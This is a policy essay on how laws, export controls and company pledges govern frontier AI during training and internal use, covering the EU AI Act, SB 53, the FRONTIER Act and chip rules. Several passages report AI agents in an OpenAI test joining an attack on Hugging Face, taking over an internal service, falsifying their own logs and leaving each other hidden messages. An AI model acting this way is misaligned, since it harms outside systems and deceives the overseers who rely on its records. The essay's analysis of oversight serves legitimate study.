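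For a state-funded project, B and F are normally both zero. A government that pays for a model to run its cyber operations doesn't expect to recover the money from customers in Spain. If the company doing this work also sells other models in Europe, the Act offers little support for using those sales as leverage over the secret project. Its duties and powers of withdrawal apply to a particular model, and nothing in Article 93 lets the Commission withdraw a safe model because its maker is careless with another one that the Act does not cover.

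### The dispute over access to Claude Mythos

The European Union's attempt to examine Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 is the best real test so far of an importing market's influence on development abroad. Anthropic judged the model too good at hacking for general release and gave it only to selected partners. Anthropic had been using the first version internally since 24 February, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 blog post.

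LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that by early May the AI Office had held talks with Anthropic but had no access to its model. Anthropic also declined to meet members of the European Parliament and officials from ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesperson said the AI Office would ensure it got access, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August. OpenAI took the opportunity to offer the Commission access to its own new model, which had similar abilities.

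Washington had more influence over Anthropic than Brussels did. In June the United States government imposed export restrictions, and Anthropic cut off access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Euronews, *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models*, 2026). Two weeks later Anthropic was free to restore Mythos 5, but at first only to certain American organisations (Euronews, *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations*, 2026).

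ENISA gained access to Mythos 5 by 10 September, three months after Anthropic first released it to selected partners, as Euronews reported in *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). The negotiations took five months, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which adds that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

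The simple model predicts most of this. Anthropic sells other models in Europe and cares about that business, but it had no general European sales of Mythos Preview to lose, and before August it could not be fined for refusing access. It gave ENISA access about five weeks after the AI Office's powers began. The timing suggests that the threat of enforcement helped, although the American restrictions had also ended by then and Anthropic may simply have been ready. Britain's AISI, which has no powers under the AI Act, was already testing Mythos 5 in late July. A good working relationship with the developer seems to have helped at least as much as a large market in getting access.

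Five months is also a long time in this field. The talks began over one model and ended with access to its successor.

### Why a sanction at market entry comes too late

A fine or a ban can deter a company before it acts. Afterwards, it can punish the company and protect the market from the next product, but it can't return stolen weights to the developer or restore a hospital's records. If a model has already helped build its successor, banning sales of the original in Europe won't undo that.

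The investigations into the summer's incidents show the delay. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, about six weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October the Commission disclosed that it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Formal cases may open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Faisal's *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

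Deterrence is also limited by how much the importing market can take from a company. In the example above, Europe can take at most $5.5 billion, and a catastrophe could cost far more. Suppose a training run has a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of damage worldwide, and precautions costing $2 billion would remove the risk. The expected damage is $4 billion, so the precautions are worth it for the world. But with a 30% chance of detection, the company's expected penalty for skipping them is at most $1.65 billion, which is less than they cost. A higher fine would narrow the gap, but only up to what the company is able to pay.

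Refusing entry may even leave the most dangerous model in use at the company that developed it. Under Measure 4.2, a company with an unacceptable model is to keep it off the market as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again. A company that only kept the model off the market would still have it running on its own servers.

### The Brussels effect

Some hope that European rules will shape AI elsewhere through the Brussels effect, a term the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined in 2012. In its de facto form, companies follow EU rules everywhere because making one product is cheaper than making two. In its de jure form, other governments copy the rules into their own law.

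Siegmann and Anderljung applied the idea to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), when the AI Act was still a draft. They tentatively concluded that both forms were likely for parts of the Act, and that the de facto form was most likely among large American technology companies selling high-risk systems. Their report came out a few months before ChatGPT and well before legislators agreed on the duties for models with systemic risk, so its forecast was about a law rather different from the one that passed.

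For frontier models, the de facto argument is in some ways stronger than it was then. A company can show Europeans a different privacy notice, but it can't easily secure the European copy of a model's weights while leaving an identical copy unprotected in Oregon. If it tests a model halfway through training to satisfy the Code, customers in Brazil benefit from the same test. European duties on development therefore probably spread when a developer wants to sell the same model everywhere.

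The de jure form has been less successful. *Risk without borders*, an analysis from the Spanish think tank Real Instituto Elcano, describes mixed reactions abroad. India looks to the Act for inspiration, China has its own framework, and the Trump administration prefers a largely hands-off approach. The analysis also finds that the Act extensively covers only one of nine kinds of malicious use, state surveillance and oppression. Four are not directly covered, including biological and chemical weapons and AI systems deliberately released with destructive goals.

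Elcano explains that many of these gaps are intentional, because other European laws already prohibit the conduct. A country that copied only the AI Act would not get those other laws. This is a sensible reason to doubt the Act's value as a template, though Elcano infers limited influence mostly from the law's content and doesn't count how many countries have copied it. Elcano also warns that the EU's recent move to simplify the Act could damage its reputation as a model for others.

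Neither the de facto nor the de jure effect helps much with a model that its developer keeps in-house. The de facto effect depends on the company wanting to sell a product in Europe, and the de jure effect depends on the company's home state passing the law itself.

### Could strict entry rules prolong internal use?

Strict rules on release might make the internal stage more dangerous by widening the gap between the models a company uses itself and those the public can see. *Beware delaying public deployment* makes this argument and lists the AI Act among the laws that could have this effect. Its main concern is that an AI that automates research will shape the goals of its successors. By the time a successor powerful enough to take over reaches the release check, it may be able to deceive the testers, or its owners may find it too useful to hold back. Meanwhile outside researchers have had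 less time to study such models, and a few people inside the company have had exclusive use of them.

The gap between a company's internal and public models depends on how often new models arrive. If a company starts using a new model internally every four months and releases each one three months later, the public has the latest model for one month in every four and is one generation behind for the other three. If a new rule delays each release by another two months, the public is always at least one generation behind, and two behind for one month in every four.

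The post's examples are weaker evidence against the AI Act than against delay in general. Anthropic chose to hold back Mythos, and the American government restricted Fable and GPT-5.6. Nobody has shown that the Act kept a frontier model internal for longer. A developer that finds European rules slow can release its model in America first, so that Europeans wait but the rest of the world can see it.

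One objection, which the post accepts, is that holding back a model that could help people build biological weapons reduces misuse in the short term. The post argues that the effect over several years is less clear, because defenders also lose access and society gets less practice with each new level of ability. Another objection is that release helps competitors, who can use the model for their own research or train on its outputs. The post describes this as plausibly the biggest downside of release, though its guess is that the benefits outweigh it. A third objection is that a delay that looks harmful by itself might make it politically easier to slow internal use later.

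These replies leave the argument unsettled, and its author admits being unsure of it. The final recommendation, against delaying release unless development and internal use are also slowed, is more convincing than the forecast. For models close to automating AI research, the post also proposes that companies release them before using them for research at all. That would expose each model to outside scrutiny early, but it would also give criminals and foreign governments early access to a very capable model, so it makes sense only if misuse is the smaller danger.

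The Code partly meets the recommendation, because Measure 4.2 covers development and use as well as sale. A company that followed it honestly would slow its internal work whenever it found the risk unacceptable, and the gap would not have to grow. But the full assessment and the Model Report are due at market entry, which is also when the AI Office can most easily check whether a company has done them. A developer under pressure will see the rule mainly as an obstacle to release, and the easiest response is to keep using the model internally while it finishes the paperwork.

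## Laws and company commitments where the model is built

The home state can act before a company offers anything for sale, because it has authority over the company itself. Its courts can fine the company, its officials can question the staff and enter the buildings, and in an emergency it can order the company to switch off the computers. An American inspector could go to the headquarters of the hypothetical company in Austin, while the EU's AI Office could inspect only its Munich branch.

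Home states already supervise other dangerous work before a product reaches customers. Kwon and Casper give two American examples. Inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission work on site at nuclear facilities with real-time access to monitoring data, and drug companies must give the Food and Drug Administration their trial protocols and results before and during testing.

American legislators have used little of this authority over AI. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so the most detailed rules on development come from states, especially California, where most of the leading developers have their headquarters.

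### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained a frontier model, or who has started training one and intends to use more than 10^26 computing operations. The law therefore applies from the start of training, even if the developer has no customers.

Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Such a company must publish a frontier AI framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. According to AGORA's copy of the text, the framework must cover how the company protects unreleased weights from outsiders and its own staff. It must also cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight mechanisms. The company must also send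 California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of those internal risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing.

The law mostly lets a company write its own safety framework and then requires the company to follow it. Breaking the framework is a violation, but the company may change it at any time, as long as it publishes any material change with a justification within 30 days. Singer and colleagues call this approach "trust but verify" in their Carnegie Endowment report of the same name. The state relies on the companies' expertise for now and collects evidence that should help it write better rules later.

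New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is not yet in force. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026 (the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendments aligned the act with California's law and gave the state's Department of Financial Services rulemaking and enforcement powers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The penalties in the table come from the legislative tracker BillTrack50.

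| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations | The same, if developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
| Registration | None | Before a large developer develops, deploys or operates a model in New York; renewed every two years |
| Risks from internal use | Confidential summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Confidential summary every three months |
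| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Report of an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who handle serious safety risks | No provisions of its own |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

By October 2026 Illinois had also enacted a law on frontier models, according to American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

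California's penalties are small. The maximum for one violation is $1 million, while the AI Act's maximum fine for a company with a worldwide turnover of $50 billion is $1.5 billion. Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. If the Attorney General caught 30% of violations, the expected fine per violation would be at most $300,000, which is probably less than a senior engineer's annual pay at such a company. The fine adds little to a large company's other reasons to comply, such as protecting its reputation and avoiding harsher laws.

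Companies without revenue are exempt from most of these requirements. A start-up without a product, such as Safe Superintelligence, would not have to publish a framework or submit summaries. It would have to report critical safety incidents once it trained a large enough model, but California could not use SB 53's civil penalty to punish a failure to report, because the penalty applies only to large frontier developers. The revenue threshold spares small companies a burden, which is reasonable for a firm that adapts someone else's model but much less so for one that can afford to train its own with 10^26 operations.

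Whistleblowers could supply some of what the summaries leave out. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" who tells the authorities, or certain colleagues, about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

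But the term "covered employee" includes only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. An engineer who maintains the training software and notices agents leaving each other messages in it would probably not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting a violation of SB 53. It offers less protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law, and there are many such dangers because SB 53 lets companies set most of their own limits.

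### The gaps Kwon and Casper found

Kwon and Casper compared the two state laws with the EU's AI Act and a federal bill, and found three gaps in how they treat internal deployment. It is often unclear whether a rule covers internal use. Companies assess their models at fixed points, but internal models change continuously. Regulators have no independent way to learn which internal models exist or what they can do.

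Both state laws require a developer's framework to describe how it reviews risks when deciding to release a model "or use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", which leaves the scope of this requirement unclear. The word could refer to the number of staff, the length of use, the number of tasks, or how far the company relies on the results. The choice of measure matters because a model with few users can still do harm. Very few staff used OpenAI's research prototype, but about 700 agents in its test joined the attack on Hugging Face.

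A separate clause narrows the gap a little by requiring the framework to cover catastrophic risks from internal use of any extent. A company could therefore skip the formal review before using a model internally, but it would still need some process for managing the risks afterwards. That process is a poor substitute for a prior review if the model might escape during its first week of use.

Kwon and Casper illustrate the problem of continuous change with a system that its developer assesses in January. Throughout February, staff retrain it every day, connect new tools and give it new work. By March it may be substantially different, although no single change was big enough to require disclosure under the company's own criteria. The next quarterly summary might mention the difference, but the regulator doesn't get the test results behind the summary.

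The lack of information is the hardest gap to close. To tell whether a law covers a company, a regulator needs to know how much computing power the company used and what it does with the model, but often the regulator can demand those facts only from a company the law already covers. New York's registration rule partly solves this by making large developers identify themselves, though they still don't have to list their internal models.

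One possible remedy is to base duties on how a system is used, such as whether it does work the company depends on or has access to sensitive infrastructure. Another is to start the duties once a developer's internal use of a new model passes a set limit on inference compute, the computing power spent on running a model. This limit would be harder to evade than a rule that relies on a word like "extensively", but it would be only a rough measure of danger. A model that sorts millions of invoices could reach it within days, while one that designs a better training method in a few runs might stay below it.

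### Whether the 2026 incidents had to be reported

Under SB 53 a developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means one of these:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes to or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

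Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said at a state hearing on 10 August that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. According to the site, SB 53 didn't cover the German wiki or the other incidents that came to light over the summer either.

Snow's answer is clearly right for the first three kinds of incident, since nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. It is less clearly right for the fourth, in which the agents took over one of OpenAI's internal services and falsified parts of their own activity logs. That looks a lot like deceiving the developer to get around its monitoring. OpenAI had designed the test to provoke hacking, not deception of its own staff, so the exception for tests may not apply. The answer would then depend on whether the episode showed a "materially"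 higher catastrophic risk. I think a regulator who wanted the report could have argued that it did. The office that receives the reports took the narrower view, and companies will presumably do the same.

New York's law would not have changed much even if it had been in force. The amended act closely follows California's, and its 72-hour deadline applies only to incidents that meet the definition.

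Under this definition, if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of an unreleased model, the developer would not have to report the theft to California until somebody was hurt. That would be too late to warn the people who might have prepared for the model.

Foreign governments might not hear of a reported incident either. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests and lets the state share them with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, but it doesn't mention other countries. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly report that anonymises and combines the incidents. German officials who wanted to know about an attack on a server in Frankfurt would still depend on the US government or the company to tell them.

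Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Two weeks later, according to Constantin, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which the company had once opposed.

### Federal proposals by what triggers them

A federal law could cover the company in Austin, which New York's law would not reach and California would have trouble reaching. Several proposals exist, and they differ most in whether the government can act during training, during internal use or only at release.

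The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require anyone developing an advanced system for use in commerce to give the Department of Energy code, training data and weights on request. The penalty for refusing is a ban on deployment, but Kwon and Casper point out that the bill defines "deploy" as giving access outside the developer's custody. The bill therefore has no means of enforcement against a developer that keeps its model in-house, and such a developer could ignore the request for years.

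President Trump's executive order of June 2026 also centres on release. It calls for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before they are released. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, so under such a framework the government might first have seen it after five months. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes a licensing system in practice, because the government had also restricted Anthropic's models through export controls and asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

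In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of an unsafe model, subject to appeal in the federal courts. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would also create a duty of care, requiring companies to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. This duty could affect training, but it is too early to say how, because the senators had not published the bill's text by 14 September.

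A House proposal goes further into development. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would require large developers to publish a framework that covers decisions about internal use, and its definition of a critical safety incident does not require actual harm. The definition does, however, leave out deception of the developer. Licensed private auditors, called independent verification organisations, would examine companies every six months. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the transparency duties and the audits would expire after three years.

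The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, developed from that draft. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Erin Houchin, one of the sponsors, cited the attack as the kind of incident that should not be kept secret (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

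The bill would bar large developers from developing, releasing or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers ownership, addresses and contacts, so it resembles a company registration more than a licence. Large developers would also have to provide quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use and undergo a yearly outside audit. The largest developers would have to give a licensed verification organisation access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and that organisation would report at least every six months. The bill states that these assessments cover internal use as well as release.

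Its incident rule is much broader than California's. Theft of weights would count even if nobody was injured, and so would "loss of control", which the bill does not define. The developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over an internal service. If that was a loss of control, the report would have been due on 8 July, the day agents in the hacking test began to reach the internet. A report would not have stopped the test by itself, but somebody outside the company would have known about the warning signs.

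The bill's strongest provision is an emergency power that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If a verification organisation found such a risk, it would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary's order would also cover models made by modifying the original weights, unless it stated otherwise, so a company could not escape it by fine-tuning the model further.

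The bill has serious weaknesses, though. A developer counts as large only if it has had more than $50 million in revenue over the past three years and at least $1 billion in AI spending. A company with $5 billion from investors and no sales would avoid the registration, the summaries and the audits. The emergency power would still apply to that company, but the government would have few ways of learning that it was needed. The bill also shields verification organisations from nearly all lawsuits, even if a model they approved causes a catastrophe. They could lose their licence for missing the danger, which gives them some incentive to look carefully.

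Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the bill would override state laws on catastrophic risk immediately and permanently, while the federal audit system would take years to set up. The bill's deadlines support the objection. If it became law on 1 January 2027, California's duties could end a year before the federal ones replaced them, because companies would not need a framework until January 2028. The largest developers would not have to hire a licensed organisation until at least a year after the government licensed the first suitable one.

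The group also complains that the bill leaves developers to judge whether a dangerous model's benefits outweigh its risks. This is true of ordinary release decisions. The verification organisation would give a second opinion, but only the Secretary could overrule the company directly, and only if the danger was imminent. In October the group proposed a narrower measure, under which developers would disclose how they use AI to build new models.

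| Proposal | During training | During internal use | At release | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Code, data and weights on request, with no effective sanction | The same | Ban for companies that do not take part | Referred to a Senate committee |
| June 2026 executive order | Nothing | Nothing | Voluntary access for the government up to 30 days before | Issued |
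| Great American AI Act | Published framework; six-monthly audits | The framework covers internal use | Transparency duties | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | Registration; emergency suspension | Quarterly summaries; audits; emergency suspension | Public report; emergency suspension | Referred to two House committees on 23 July |
| Senate draft | Possibly a duty of care in design | Unknown | Government may block release | No text by mid-September |
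| Americans for Responsible Innovation, October 2026 | Disclosure of how AI helps to build models | The same | Nothing specific | Advocacy proposal |

### China's rules

China is the other main home state, and its government has at least as much authority over its companies as the American government has over its own. But its main rules on generative AI, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes companies and research institutions that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public.

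Once a company offers a service, its duties also cover training. It must use data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and take steps to improve the quality of the data. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment and must register their algorithms. The AI Act works in a similar way for a model sold in Europe. A laboratory in Hangzhou that kept its model to itself would have as few duties under these measures as the company in Austin has under European law. This limit makes sense for a government concerned mainly with what its citizens read, since the public doesn't see the output of an internal model.

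Later trial measures on ethics review, in force since December 2023, do cover research. They require institutions that work on ethically sensitive AI to set up a review committee. Some projects, including highly autonomous decision systems for situations that endanger safety or health, need a second review by outside experts. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state in general terms to stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks. None of these rules uses a compute threshold or requires regular reports on internal use, so they give Chinese regulators less routine information about frontier development than SB 53 gives California's. But Chinese regulators can also ask for information informally, and a Chinese company would find it hard to refuse.

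### A licence before training

A stricter home state could require a licence before a large training run. The developer would apply with an estimate of the computing power, a plan for protecting the weights, and a list of tests to run during training. The regulator could refuse, or attach conditions, such as requiring the developer to halt training if the model passed a certain level of hacking skill.

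The closest American attempt was California's SB 1047. It would have required developers, before training a model, to adopt a safety protocol and the means to shut the model down, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. It would also have banned the release or use of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and created a state board to oversee model development. The bill was milder than a licence because developers would not have needed the state's permission to begin training. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

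Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI thinks the bill's audits could have helped prevent such incidents. The argument for the audits is better than the one for the shutdown requirement, because OpenAI was always able to stop the test, but its staff saw the early signals and decided they didn't need to stop it.

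Critics in 2024 called the risks hypothetical, and eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom opposing the bill. That objection looks weaker now, although two of the eight, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said in 2026 that they did not regret their position. Khanna prefers federal regulation. A better objection is what Singer and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. If a government acts too early, it may entrench rules that don't work, and if it acts too late, it leaves the public exposed. Licensing especially risks acting too early, because the regulator has to decide before there is a model to test. The decision would rest on the developer's security, its record and a forecast.

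Compute thresholds also go out of date. Stix and colleagues assumed that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. A licence requirement fixed at 10^26 operations would still cover the newest and largest models but gradually stop covering models as dangerous as the ones that prompted it. California's Department of Technology has to review SB 53's definitions every year. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold but not lower it.

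The biggest drawback of licensing would be delay. If each licence application took two months and a developer started three large training runs a year, it could spend half the year waiting, unless it prepared one run while training another. Rivals in countries that don't require a licence would not face this delay. Licensing would also favour companies that can afford the lawyers, which might leave even fewer companies developing frontier models.

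### Supervision of the whole company

A regulator could supervise the developer continuously, as bank supervisors do with banks, instead of approving each training run. Kwon and Casper describe a range of options. At the low end are auditable records of every change to an internal system, and at the high end are regular inspections and automatic monitoring. The inspectors would not have to decide when development ends and internal deployment begins, because they would look at both.

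METR's pilot in early 2026 shows roughly what this would involve, but it depended on the companies' voluntary cooperation. A legal duty could stop them from withdrawing and limit what they may withhold from the published account.

California may move in this direction. Governor Newsom has signed bills that set up a system of independent verification organisations and a state register of AI auditors. On 18 November 2026 the state published further recommendations, summarised in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). They include state safety standards for all AI companies, independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, and the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. California could also cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor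 without human input. Newsom had vetoed a milder version of some of these measures two years earlier.

These are recommendations, not law, and the federal bills could override them before they take effect. The cap would also require measuring how much of the research AI was doing. That would be hard, since METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and produced only a rough estimate of something simpler, how much faster the company's models were improving.

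Supervision needs people who understand frontier models well enough to notice problems, and most of them work for the companies that build the models. It would also require secure premises, because a supervisor with access to every developer's methods would be a valuable target for spies. Kwon and Casper reply that banking, nuclear power and medicine all have ways to let officials check confidential information without publishing it. Supervisors who spend years inside one company may also come to share its views, and AI companies can offer them much higher salaries.

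Supervision fits the dangers of internal deployment better than licensing does. Whether a model escapes, gets stolen or speeds up research beyond anyone's ability to check it depends largely on what the company does after training begins, which a regulator can only guess at when granting a licence. But unlike supervision, a licence can keep a careless developer from starting. A regulator could combine the two by licensing the company and then supervising its work, without requiring a separate application for each training run.

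### What the companies have offered

Voluntary steps can take effect faster than any of these laws. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend). He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue.

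The six-week delay probably has little effect on overall progress, because other developers are still training and Anthropic can use the time to prepare a better run. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of its length. The delay may still be worthwhile if the company uses it to protect the weights properly, since stronger security is useful even if progress barely slows.

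Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which aims to make models more capable. The wait limits internal deployment directly, while most of the laws address it only through paperwork. If a new model arrived every four months, the wait would take up about an eighth of that time. Two weeks is enough to run many tests and read some of the results, but some dangerous behaviors may appear only after months of real work. At the same time, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. A long pause on release combined with a short pause on internal use would widen the gap between the models the company has and those the public can examine.

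On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer could pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to TNW's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They suggested basing the limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and is closely related to pretraining loss.

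Unlike a rule about sales, such a limit would apply to models that are never released, and it would be fairly easy to state as a number. But Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, who published the company's own figures on 4 December and offered to collaborate, argued that perplexity is an incomplete measure and easy to game. Kaplan also warned that the limit would push developers toward more reinforcement learning. A company near the limit could stop improving its pretraining, put the computing power into reinforcement learning instead, and keep producing more capable agents with the same score. Khanna blames reinforcement learning for OpenAI's incident. If Khanna is even partly right, the limit would encourage the kind of training that most needs watching.

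None of these offers binds anyone yet. OpenAI's proposal needs other developers to agree, and Anthropic can end its experiment at any time. Anthropic could make the 14-day wait enforceable by writing it into the framework that SB 53 requires. If the company then used a new model for research before the 14 days were up, California could fine it up to $1 million, unless it had already published a new framework without the wait.

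## Export controls on chips, computing services and models

A state can also influence development abroad by refusing to supply what developers need for training. Under an export control, a seller needs a licence from its own government to send goods abroad, and the government can refuse if it distrusts the buyer or the intended use. Frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips that few companies can make, so a state that controls their supply can slow a foreign developer before a training run begins, even if that developer never plans to sell anything abroad. The United States has used export controls against Chinese AI developers since October 2022, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

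### From the chip factory to the training run

The supply chain starts with ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Factories, especially TSMC's in Taiwan, use these machines to make chips designed by Nvidia and other companies. Server makers build the chips into computers, and data centre operators buy the computers and rent out their computing power. Developers use that power to train models.

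American rules apply to much of this chain even outside the United States, because they also cover foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls and decides on licence applications.

| Step | Whom BIS can refuse | How the rule works in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chip | Chip designers from countries that need a licence | The factory must presume that an advanced chip is a controlled one, and these designers have few ways to rebut that |
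| Selling the chip | Buyers in China, Chinese-owned companies anywhere, most buyers in five other countries | The seller needs a licence |
| Running the data centre | Operators that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies | The seller or the operator needs a licence |
| Renting computing power | Chinese developers, indirectly | They lose access if the operator can't get a licence |
| Using a finished model | All foreign nationals, in the case of two Anthropic models in June 2026 | BIS no longer requires this licence |

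Europe buys its frontier models from abroad, but it exports machines used to make the chips they run on. In principle, the Netherlands could slow AI development everywhere, including in the United States, by blocking ASML's exports. The effect would take years, because chip factories would keep using the machines they already have. A ban would also be hard to limit to AI, since the same factories make chips for phones and hospital scanners.

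### Chips and weeks for a run of 10^26 operations

The number of chips a developer has determines how long a training run takes. Each processor in Nvidia's GB300 servers can do about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, according to the company's specifications. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. If the developer gets 40% of the specified speed, or 10^15 useful operations per second per chip, a run of 10^26 operations needs 10^11 seconds of chip time, which is about 165,000 weeks on a single chip.

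| Chips | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|
| 20,000 | 8.3 weeks |
| 10,000 | 16.5 weeks |
| 5,000 | 33 weeks |
| 300 | 10.6 years |

A developer that loses half of its 10,000 chips can let the training run take 33 weeks, settle for a model trained with half as many operations, or wait for better training methods to make up the difference. If those methods triple efficiency every year, as Stix and colleagues assumed, they make up for the lost chips in log 2 ÷ log 3 years, or about seven and a half months. If the developer loses nine tenths of its chips, this takes about 25 months.

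These delays shrink when research speeds up. If automated research raised the yearly gain to ninefold, the developer would make up for the lost half in less than four months. Chip controls therefore buy the least time in the situation where other countries would most want it. (The sum covers only the main run. Developers also need chips for experiments and for serving customers, so a real shortage would hurt in more places.)

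### The November rule on overseas data centres

Until November 2026, a Chinese developer could often rent chips that it was not allowed to buy. Engineers in Beijing could, for example, use chips located in Malaysia. BIS concluded in 2009 that its regulations did not cover supplying computing power over a network, and confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

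Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, became the best-known case. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said that Moonshot had acquired GB300 servers and used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026)). Kratsios said this broke American export rules. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan's *White House* (2026)). According to Chen's *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (2026), Moonshot was looking for more of Nvidia's newest chips to train a much larger successor to Kimi K3.

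The new rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to an overseas data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to a company headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. A data centre operator that later takes on such a customer also needs a licence, even if it bought the chips legitimately. BIS will judge applications case by case. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

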